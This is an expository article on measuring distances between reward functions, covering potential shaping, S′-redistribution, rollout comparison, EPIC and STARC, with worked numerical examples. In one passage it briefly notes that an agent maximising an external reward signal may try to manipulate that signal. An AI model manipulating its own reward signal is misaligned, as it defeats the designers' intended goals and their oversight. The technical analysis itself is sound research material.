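# Distances between reward functions as measures of how far a value has moved

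## Values as reward functions, and why ordinary distance misleads

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen to an agent, with higher numbers for what the agent should bring about. Researchers state goals this way in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A distance between reward functions measures how much two such goals differ. Researchers developed these distances to check how far a reward function that a program had inferred from human demonstrations or judgements lies from the right one. The distances are also relevant to an agent that must revise its goal and wants to change it as little as possible, because that aim has no definite meaning without a measure of how far the goal has moved.

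An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, so an agent that replaces its model may have to revise a goal it was content with. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of states and objects that a model contains. In the paper's example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of holding a region of space at a given temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the goal no longer gives a definite score to the states the agent now believes in. People go through something similar, and the entry *ontological crisis* on the discussion forum LessWrong describes a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences around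 a new picture of the world. De Blanc proposed mapping new states back to old ones, which yields a new goal, but other remedies would yield other new goals. Choosing the one that disturbs the old goal least, as theorists of belief revision already try to do with beliefs, requires a distance between goals.

A reward function here scores what happens in the agent's model of the world. The word "reward" can mislead, since it suggests a signal that reaches the agent from outside. An agent whose goal was to maximise such a signal would avoid the crisis, because its inputs stay defined when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this solution because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

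### Three outcomes, three numbers

An agent in a start state can take one of three actions, which lead to outcomes A, B and C respectively, and then the episode ends. This is a very simple Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent acting over time. Its state space, the set of situations the model distinguishes, consists of the start and the three outcomes. Its transition function τ gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Here each action always leads to its own outcome, but in a different process the action for A might lead to C one time in four. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Only three transitions can occur here, so three numbers, such as (4, 0, −1), fully specify the agent's value.

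A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return J(π) is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 received two steps late counts for 3.24. With three outcomes and a single step, the discount has no effect, and J = 4P(A) − P(C).

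The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return. It contains more information than the ranking of outcomes because policies can be random. With rewards of (4, 0, −1) for A, B and C, a coin toss between A and C has an expected return of 1.5, so it ranks above a certain B, which returns 0. With rewards of (4, 3, −1), the outcomes stay in the same order, but a certain B now returns 3 and ranks above the coin toss, which still returns 1.5 on average.

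Regret is the return an agent loses, measured by one reward function, because it followed another. An agent that follows (0, 1, −1) goes to B. Measured by (4, 0, −1), it loses 4 points out of a range of 5 between the best policy and the worst, or 80 per cent. If the agent instead follows (4, 0, −1) and the loss is measured by (0, 1, −1), it loses 1 point out of 2, or 50 per cent. Regret is therefore not a distance as it stands, since a distance should be the same in both directions.

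In the strict mathematical sense, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is symmetric, is zero only between a thing and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The triangle inequality is useful when an agent revises its goal repeatedly, because it ensures that the total drift from the original goal never exceeds the sum of the separate steps. A pseudometric has the same properties, except that two different objects may be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that a pseudometric therefore suits reward functions better, because reward functions with different numbers can be equivalent.

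### Where straight-line distance goes wrong

The obvious metric is straight-line distance, or L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the numbers. A footnote in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to reject it. For any reward function R and positive constant c, R and cR rank all policies alike, but a large enough c puts them arbitrarily far apart. For positive ε, εR and −εR rank all policies in opposite orders (unless R is constant), but a small enough ε puts them arbitrarily close together.

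| First reward function | Second reward function | L2 distance | Policy orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, −1) | (400, 0, −100) | 408.2 | identical |
| (4, 0, −1) | (104, 100, 99) | 173.2 | identical |
| (4, 0, −1) | (4, −1, 0) | 1.41 | same best choice, B and C swapped |
| (0.04, 0, −0.01) | (−0.04, 0, 0.01) | 0.08 | opposite |

By this measure, an agent that reversed its weak preferences would have barely changed, while one that only switched to a smaller unit of reward would have changed about five thousand times as much.

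Dividing each triple by its own length removes the effect of the unit but not of the zero point. Adding 100 to every outcome doesn't change the policy ordering, since the agent gets exactly one outcome whatever it does. This is a simple instance of potential shaping, a family of additions to a reward function that preserve the ordering. Yet after the division, (104, 100, 99) is still 1.06 away from (4, 0, −1), which orders policies identically, and only 0.04 away from (96, 100, 101), which orders them in reverse. The last two distances differ so much because the added constant is much larger than the differences between outcomes, which represent the preferences.

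Comparing two reward functions only on recorded data is no safer. Suppose the records contain outcomes A and B but never C, and a program uses them to learn rewards of (4, 0, 50) for A, B and C. This reward function fits every record perfectly, but an agent that optimises it chooses C. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that optimisation shifts the agent away from the data distribution on which the reward function was checked.

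### Scoring a trained policy instead

If comparing reward numbers is misleading, comparing behaviour seems better, and most work on learned rewards has done that. One trains a policy on the learned reward function, then scores the policy's behaviour with the true reward function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It is resource-intensive, and in some settings risky. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, design reward functions for lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, and check how closely the learned and true reward functions agree in ranking 500 trajectories (recorded sequences of events).

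The score depends on both the reward function and the procedure that optimised it, and a single number cannot separate their effects. This is a more serious objection than the computation required. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022) raise it in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, as do Gleave and colleagues. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds that chance events in the environment also affect the score.

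In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model markedly more slowly than less accurate ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as the ground truth. The perfectly accurate reward model ordered all outputs exactly as the ground truth did but gave them scores that were close together. Five others, learned from data, agreed with the ground truth on only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's own outputs. The training method, policy gradient, nudges a policy towards outputs that score above its current average, so the policy improves slowly when all the likely outputs score about the same.

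Squeezing the scores can change the ranking of random policies, so a defender of the rollout method might call that result fair. This defense doesn't cover another result from the same experiment. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), training on an imperfect reward model raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground-truth reward itself. Any distance puts the true reward function at zero from itself, but at that stage of training the rollout method ranks it behind a proxy.

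*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this can happen. The best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and all the rest earn −1. In the simplest setting, the policy's internal score for an output grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the policy starts with probability 0.01 on the best output, 0.5 on the mediocre one and 0.49 on the rest, so its average reward is −0.08. The best output's score then grows at 0.01 × 1.08, or about 0.011, while the mediocre one's grows about 40 times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.44. The policy shifts toward the mediocre output and stalls there. If the mediocre output's reward is falsely set to −1 instead, the policy moves directly toward the best output. Shang and colleagues prove, for simplified policies and exact gradients,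 that the time saved grows without limit as the starting probability of the best output shrinks.

The starting policy matters in practice too. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, the reward model that worked best differed from one language model to another.

Shang and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a proxy reward solely by how much it deviates from the true reward, and they fault existing reward distances for ignoring the effect on training. That seems right for choosing a reward function for a particular training run. But ignoring that effect is an advantage when measuring how far a goal has moved, because the measure should depend only on the two goals, not on the learning algorithm or its starting point.

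The rollout method would still fail with perfect optimisation, because a trained policy shows only which option is best under a reward function in one environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a program that learns the order A, C, B. For example, the rewards for A, B and C could be (4, 0, −1) for the user and (4, −1, 0) in the learned function. An agent optimising either function chooses A, so the regret is zero. If A becomes unavailable, an agent optimising the learned function chooses C, the worst outcome for the user.

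Two reward functions that agree on the best action in one environment can disagree in another, even if every option stays available. For example, A is the best choice under both (4, 0, −1) and (4, 0, −20) when every action succeeds. If trying for A leads to C one time in four, the attempt is worth 2.75 under the first reward function and −2 under the second, so B becomes the best choice under the second. Gleave and colleagues give a fuller example on a three-by-three grid, where two reward functions share an optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. Once the agent can slip, the optimal policy under one of them takes a detour with a 1-point penalty to stay clear of a "cliff" with a 4-point penalty.

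A form of this problem also occurs in robotics. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a policy's success rate after optimisation does not show whether the robot has learned to act on the wrong object. The paper covers drawer and stacking tasks in simulation and a drawer task on hardware.

### What a good distance should do

A usable distance should be a pseudometric that is zero exactly when two reward functions order policies the same way, whatever unit and zero point they use. Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a blog summary of the 2023 paper of that name, wants the distance to be small if and only if optimising either reward function leads to similar outcomes. If a small distance did not cap the regret, an agent could make a "small" revision and lose most of what it cared about. The agent would also turn down harmless revisions if a large distance did not imply that some policy favoured under the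 new reward function would do badly under the old one. Regret has to be measured as a share of the range between best and worst, like the 4 points out of 5 earlier, because otherwise the choice of unit would matter again.

Gleave and colleagues add that, for practical use, the distance should take little computation and stay stable across different samples of the transitions used to compare the two reward functions. It should also predict how well policies trained on those reward functions will perform, so the rollout method is still useful for checking the distance.

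It is less clear how much the distance should depend on the environment. Suppose two reward functions agree on A, B and C but disagree about a fourth outcome, D, which no action can currently reach. They rank all available policies identically, so an agent could treat them as the same value if it is sure of its surroundings, but not if it expects D to become reachable. Allowing for every possible environment, however, limits what a distance can guarantee. Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in all of them. For example, if a fault sends the agent to a random outcome whatever it does, all policies earn the same reward on average, so optimizing (4, 0, −1) works as well as optimizing its exact opposite, (−4, 0, 1).

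## Which reward functions express the same value

A pseudometric divides reward functions into groups whose members are at distance zero from one another. Two members of a group are equally far from any reward function outside it, by the triangle inequality, so they are interchangeable under that distance. Anyone designing such a distance must therefore first decide which reward functions express the same value.

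Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that behaviour only partially identifies a reward function, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. To find out what behaviour can't determine, researchers catalogued the changes to a reward function that preserve an agent's preferences. The three that matter here are positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

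### Rewritings that change no preference

Positive scaling, which is multiplication by a positive constant, only changes the unit of reward. It is less obvious that potential shaping preserves the value. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Programmers often add rewards as hints to speed up learning, but these can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. A programmer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so without discounting the bicycle collects more by rolling back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv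 and Alstrøm made this mistake in 1998 in a more complicated cycling task, and their agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Deducting 3 points for each step back repairs the hint. In general, the programmer can assign each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Apart from the discount, potential works like altitude on a walk, where the climbs and descents add up to the difference in height between the two ends, whatever the route.

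Take γ = 0.9 and a trajectory that passes through states with potentials of 5, 10 and 20 and then reaches a terminal state, where the episode ends and the potential is 0. The three additions are 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, then 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, then 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20. With discounting they come to 4 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 20 = −5. An agent that goes straight from the first state to the end gets a single addition of 0.9 × 0 − 5, which is also −5. In symbols:

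[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every potential between Φ(s₀) and Φ(s_T) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. After T steps, only the Φ(s₀) term and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. The latter is zero if s_T is a terminal state, and otherwise approaches zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

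A policy doesn't affect the start state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ(s₀). This holds in every environment because the calculation doesn't use the transition function. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) also prove the converse, that a bounded reward function whose total depends only on where a trajectory starts is a shaping term.

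In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, a potential of 4 at the start and 0 at the outcomes turns the rewards (4, 0, −1) into (0, −4, −5). So an agent that never receives a positive reward can have the same value as one that mostly receives positive rewards.

But whether shaping preserves the optimal policies depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the additions 4, 8 and −20 have a discounted total of 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, while the direct route still gets −5, so the shaping now favours the detour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that whenever actions can affect what happens next, some shaping done with one discount factor changes the optimal policies under any other.

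S′-redistribution, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced, moves reward among the possible next states of an action. The only condition is that the action's average reward stays the same:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)], with s′ drawn from τ(s, a)

The earlier attempt at A slips to C one time in four, so with rewards of 4 for reaching A and −1 for slipping, its expected reward is 2.75. Rewards of 3 for A and 2 for the slip also average 2.75. Choosing C outright still earns −1, because a reward function can give different rewards for reaching the same state by different actions. Trajectories where the attempt succeeds now earn 3 instead of 4, and those where it slips earn 2 instead of −1. But no policy's expected return changes, because a policy chooses only the action and doesn't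 control whether the attempt slips. If the attempt never failed, the reward for slipping could be any number, since a slip would have probability zero.

All this holds only for the transition function used to compute the averages. Suppose choosing B guarantees 2 points, and the chance of slipping rises to one in two. The attempt is now worth 1.5 under the original rewards, which makes B the better choice, but 2.5 under the redistributed rewards, which makes the attempt better. The disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For example, rewards of 15.5 for A and −35.5 for the slip still average 2.75 at the old odds, but they average −10 at the new odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's transition probabilities change, for any expected reward one chooses, some redistribution that was harmless before the change gives the action that expected reward after it.

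### Three relations between reward functions

These rewritings preserve different things, and it is easy to run the resulting relations together.

| Two reward functions have | Rewritings that preserve this | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the same optimal policies in one environment | any that keep the best actions best | (4, 0, −1) and (4, −1, 0), if every action succeeds |
| the same optimal policies in every environment | shaping and scaling, plus some special cases | (4, 0, −1) and (108, 100, 98) |
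| the same policy ordering in one environment | exactly shaping, scaling and S′-redistribution | 4 for A and −1 for a slip; 3 for A and 2 for a slip |

Sharing optimal policies in one environment is a weak condition. Skalse and colleagues describe every change to a reward function that meets it. Each state s can be given any new value Ψ(s), provided the new reward R₂ makes E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] equal to Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal and less than Ψ(s) for every action that was not. The shortfall can be any size, so (4, 0, −1) can become (1, 0.99, −1000).

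Agreement in every environment is a much stricter requirement. Shaping and scaling guarantee it. Ng and colleagues also proved a narrower converse, about a term that a designer adds without knowing the reward function or the environment. If the term is not a shaping term, then for some reward function and some transition function, the old and new sets of optimal policies have no member in common, as Gleave and colleagues put it.

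Jenner and colleagues strengthen this converse by showing that it holds even when the designer knows some limits on the transitions. A designer may know, for instance, that an agent on a grid can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. Shaping is still the only safe addition to the reward, provided that different actions may lead to different next states wherever more than one next state is possible. They also show that for terms that must work under all the transitions the designer considers possible, preserving the optimal policies is equivalent to preserving the whole policy ordering.

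The converse can fail for a particular pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate give a counterexample in which R₁ gives a reward of 1 if action a₁ in state s₁ leaves the agent in s₁, and 0.5 if it moves the agent to s₂. R₂ swaps these two rewards, and both functions give zero for everything else. No combination of shaping and scaling turns R₁ into R₂, yet they order policies identically under every transition function. Suppose the agent stays with probability p and otherwise moves to s₂. The action's average reward is then 0.5 + 0.5p under R₁ and 1 − 0.5p under R₂. Both averages are positive and nothing else carries reward, so R₂ acts as a positive multiple of R₁, by a factor that falls from 2 to 0.5 as p goes from 0 to 1. The example is special because only one action carries reward. If a second action elsewhere did too, the relative weight of the two actions would generally depend on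 p, and the reward functions would order policies differently in some environments.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a single environment, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, applied in any order, can turn one into the other. Reward functions with the same ordering also share their optimal policies, but two reward functions can share their optimal policies and still order other policies differently, as (4, 0, −1) and (4, −1, 0) do.

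Published distances differ in which reward functions they treat as equivalent. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), proposed by Gleave and colleagues, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and scaling. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for them to have the same optimal policies in every environment. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out that the EPIC distance can be positive even when two reward functions order policies identically everywhere. Their STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics are zero exactly when two reward functions order policies identically in one given environment. A reward function that gives the risky attempt 4 for success and −1 for a slip therefore expresses the same value under STARC as one that gives 3 and 2, as long as the chance of slipping stays at one in four. Under EPIC, the two express different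 values.

### How much room real differences have

A reward function has |S|²|A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and most of them are redundant. The reward functions that give every policy the same return form a linear subspace, since adding two of them or multiplying one by a constant gives another. Adding any member of this subspace to a reward function leaves the policy ordering unchanged.

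The subspace has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, or |A| − 1 independent comparisons between actions in each state. S′-redistribution leaves only the average reward of each action in each state, which is |S||A| numbers. Shaping then removes one degree of freedom per state, because each state has its own potential. For one experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. A reward function there consists of 4,096 numbers, but only 96 dimensions affect how it ranks policies.

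A picture in the appendix to *STARC* shows why the theorem about policy orderings is true. A policy's occupancy measure lists the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition. Expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of the reward multiplied by that number, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides and |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Two linear functions that vary over a solid shape can rank its points identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The positive multiple comes from scaling the reward, and the constant comes from shaping and S′-redistribution, the changes that add the same amount to every policy's return.

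In the example with A, B and C, only the start state offers a choice, so adding the same amount to all three rewards doesn't change the ordering of policies. Subtracting the average from each triple removes this shift and puts all the triples on a plane, where (4, 0, −1) becomes (3, −1, −2). Multiplying a triple by a positive number also preserves the ordering and changes only its distance from the centre of the plane. Each policy ordering therefore corresponds to a point on a circle, except for total indifference, which sits at the centre.

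On this circle, (4, 0, −1) lies 38 degrees from (4, 3, −1) but only 22 degrees from (4, −1, 0), even though only the second changes the order of the outcomes, by swapping B and C. The swap is the smaller change because B and C were almost tied to begin with, whereas raising B from 0 to 3 reverses its ranking against many gambles, such as the earlier coin toss.

### Why sharing the best policy cannot mean distance zero

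Someone who cares only about what an agent does might want a distance that is zero whenever two reward functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment. If the distance is also continuous, so that slight changes to the rewards change it only slightly, it has to be zero for every pair of reward functions.

Take (4, 0, −1), which makes A the best outcome, and (0, 4, −1), which makes B the best. Between them lie reward functions that make A and B tie, such as (1, 1, 0). For any small positive ε, (1 + ε, 1, 0) favours A and (1, 1 + ε, 0) favours B. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

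d((4, 0, −1), (0, 4, −1)) ≤ d((4, 0, −1), (1 + ε, 1, 0)) + d((1 + ε, 1, 0), (1, 1 + ε, 0)) + d((1, 1 + ε, 0), (0, 4, −1))

The first and last terms on the right-hand side are zero because each compares two reward functions with the same best outcome. The middle term compares two almost identical reward functions, so by continuity it tends to zero as ε does. The distance on the left doesn't depend on ε, so it must be zero.

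The same steps work for C. On the circle, the reward functions that favour A, B and C fill three arcs of 120 degrees each, and neighbouring arcs meet at a tie. Larger environments have more regions, one for each policy that some reward function makes uniquely optimal, but a chain of ties still connects any two regions. The argument requires reward functions to differ meaningfully in at least two dimensions. With only two outcomes, the only reward function that makes them tie is indifferent to everything, so a distance could acceptably jump there.

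A distance between reward functions need not be continuous. Setting it to 0 between reward functions with the same optimal policies and 1 between all others gives a valid pseudometric, but it measures only whether the optimal policies have changed, not how far the value has moved. For example, it puts (1.001, 1, 0) and (1, 1.001, 0) at the maximum distance of 1, although an agent that follows the wrong one loses only about 0.1 per cent of the range between best and worst.

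Policy orderings don't have this problem. Each ordering occupies a single point of the circle rather than an arc, so two different orderings meet only at the centre, and there is no tie between them that could let the distance shrink to zero.

### The jump at indifference

Any distance that ignores scale must be discontinuous at the reward function that is zero everywhere. If multiplying rewards by a positive constant changes nothing, then d(εR₁, εR₂) = d(R₁, R₂) for every positive ε. As ε approaches zero, εR₁ and εR₂ both approach the zero reward function, so a distance that was continuous there would also have to approach zero. Since the distance doesn't change with ε, it would have to be zero for every pair, including a reward function and its exact opposite.

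STARC metrics remove the redundant parts of each reward function, then divide what remains by its size. If nothing remains, the reward function expresses indifference and is left at zero. When the same norm measures both size and distance, every preference, however faint, is at distance 1 from indifference, and exact opposites are at distance 2. EPIC uses a correlation, which is undefined when one of the two quantities never varies, so it gives no distance from indifference.

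The jump makes sense for an agent that optimises perfectly, because an agent with rewards of (0.004, 0, −0.001) goes to A just as reliably as one with rewards of (4, 0, −1), while an indifferent agent might go anywhere. The jump is harder to justify when the rewards are estimates. The reward functions (0.001, 0, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0) differ by only a thousandth of a point in two places, yet they lie 120 degrees apart on the circle. If the estimates are accurate only to a hundredth of a point, that distance mostly reflects noise.

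If two reward functions order policies differently, and neither is indifferent to everything, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues cite this as an earlier theorem. So a reward function cannot merely refine another by breaking some of its ties, unless the other is indifferent to everything.

### What utility theory would count as the same

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered a simpler version of the question. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome some probability. If the agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, it acts as though it were maximising its average utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome. The choices determine these utilities up to a positive affine change, which multiplies them all by a positive constant and adds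 the same constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For a single choice among A, B and C, these are exactly the changes that scaling and a common shift allow.

When an agent acts over many steps, the outcomes are whole trajectories, and the utility of a trajectory is its discounted return. Skalse and colleagues, in the paper that introduced S′-redistribution, show that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the reward function up to positive scaling and potential shaping with the same potential at every start state, except for the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Such shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every trajectory, so scaling and shaping together produce the positive affine change in utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

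The policy ordering leaves more of the reward function undetermined than this. It permits different potentials at different start states, as well as S′-redistribution, because policies can't produce every lottery over trajectories. A policy can't determine the start state. It also can't guarantee that an attempt at A succeeds if such attempts fail one time in four, so the choice between policies never depends on whether slipping to C is worse than choosing B. If B is worth 2 points, slipping is worse than B when its reward is −1 and exactly as good when its reward is 2. A judge comparing finished trajectories could tell these two reward functions apart, but an agent that could only choose policies would behave the same way under either.

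Whether the two reward functions express the same value therefore depends on whether a value includes judgments of lucky and unlucky outcomes. An agent that is certain of its transition function doesn't need those judgments. But an agent that has just replaced its model of the world may also have changed its estimate of the odds of slipping, and the judgments it treated as redundant under the old odds can determine what it should do under the new ones.

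## EPIC: comparing rewards without knowing the environment

An agent that may be wrong about the odds of slipping needs a distance that doesn't depend on those odds. EPIC meets this need because it ignores only scaling and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues, who presented EPIC at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, left out the transition function because a designer usually knows which states and actions exist but can learn how the environment responds only by interacting with it. The system may also later have to work in an environment that responds differently.

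EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard version that shaping can't affect, then measures how closely the two standard versions correlate.

### Removing the shaping

The standard version is the canonically shaped reward. Computing it requires a distribution over states and another over actions, which the user chooses. Let S and S′ be two independent random states from the first distribution, and A a random action from the second. Then

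C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The last three terms are built from the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the average reward overall. Shaping R with a potential Φ changes all four terms, but the changes add up to zero. Below, m is the average potential of a random state.

| Term | What shaping adds to it | What this cancels |
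|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) | the potential of s′ |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm | the potential of s |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γm − γ²m | the leftover averages |

The last cancellation works because S and S′ come from the same distribution and so have the same average potential. The final term also removes any constant c added to every reward, since c + γc − c − γc = 0.

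A small example has two states, 0 and 1, one action, γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions. Moving from 0 to 1 earns 1, and every other transition earns 0. The average reward is 0.5 for transitions from state 0, 0 for transitions from state 1 and 0.25 overall, so the canonical reward for moving from 0 to 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Shaping the reward with a potential of 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1 changes the reward for this move to 2 and the three averages to 1, −1.5 and −0.25. The canonical reward is still 2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) − 1 − 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.375.

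| Move | Reward | Canonical reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Its canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −2 | −2 | 0.125 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −1 | −0.125 |

The L2 distance between the original and shaped rewards is √(0 + 1 + 4 + 1) = √6, or about 2.45, although they express the same value. Their canonical versions are identical.

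In both canonical columns, the rewards for the two moves out of each state average zero. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical reward this way in their slides, as the shaped and shifted version of R in which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero. Shaping moves reward earlier or later in time, so a reward function has infinitely many shaped versions, but only one of them meets this condition.

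The averages combine every state with every possible next state, including pairs that never follow one another in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where the system is used. But as Wulfe and colleagues point out, a learned reward function can give meaningless numbers for transitions unlike any in its training data. DARD and SRRD address this drawback.

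Every canonical reward uses these averages, so an error in the reward for one transition affects the canonical rewards of others. If the reward for going from x to x′ by action u is wrong by λ, the canonicalisation correction is wrong by at most λ(1 + γp(x))p(u)p(x′), where p is the probability under the chosen distributions. In the two-state example, an error of 1 shifts a correction by up to 0.625. With 100 states and 10 actions, all equally likely, the same error shifts it by about 0.001. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the distributions widely.

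### Correlating what remains

The second step needs a coverage distribution, which gives a probability to each transition. Over transitions from this distribution, EPIC takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites. A value above 0.71 means the two reward functions tend to disagree. Changing the unit of reward doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC doesn't need a separate step to remove differences in scale.

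On the circle of preferences over A, B and C, the correlation between two triples is the cosine of the angle between them, and the Pearson distance D is the sine of half that angle. The triple (4, 0, −1) is 22 degrees from (4, −1, 0), which gives a distance of 0.19, and 38 degrees from (4, 3, −1), which gives 0.33.

The square root makes D satisfy the triangle inequality. If two quantities are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared gap between them is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². D is therefore half of an ordinary straight-line distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Without the root, three reward functions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees would have gaps of 0.25 between neighbours but 0.75 between the outer two, so an agent that revised its reward function from the first to the second and then to the third would have moved further overall than the sum of the two revisions.

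In the two-state example, a second reward function could give a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 to state 0 instead of from state 0 to state 1. The raw rewards have a correlation of −0.33, as though the goals were mildly opposed. The canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.45. The sign changes because canonicalisation accounts for what a move leads to. Under the first reward function, going back to state 0 earns no reward, but it lets the agent collect the next one, so both reward functions favour switching states over staying put.

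The example also shows a limit of EPIC. The agent has only one action, so all reward functions order its policies identically, yet EPIC puts these two 0.45 apart. EPIC calculates the distance from only the reward values and the chosen distributions, so it doesn't account for what the agent can choose between.

In a large environment, a program estimates the distance from samples. It correlates the rewards on one batch of transitions and computes the averages from another batch of states and actions. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in a simple control task in 17 seconds, using 4,096 samples in each batch. The widest 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.023. Training policies on the same reward functions took just over four hours.

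### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem caps the regret of an agent that optimises the wrong reward function. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for R_A and R_B, and let D be the EPIC distance between the two reward functions. Then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the optimal policies do. It is large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no such K exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

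The proof first divides each canonical reward by its size. The average absolute difference between the resulting rewards, over the coverage distribution, is at most 2D. At each step, a policy makes any given transition with at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution, and the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Comparing π_A with π_B involves one such difference for each policy, which doubles the bound. Undoing the division multiplies the bound by the size of R_A's canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂ because each of its four terms has size at most ‖R_A‖₂. The factors 2, 2 and 4 multiply to give the 16 in the final bound.

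The theorem is strong because D doesn't depend on the transition function. A uniform coverage distribution gives every transition a probability of 1/(|S|²|A|), so K never needs to exceed |S|²|A|. A single measurement of D therefore bounds the regret in every environment with those states and actions, and the regret in all of them goes to zero as D does.

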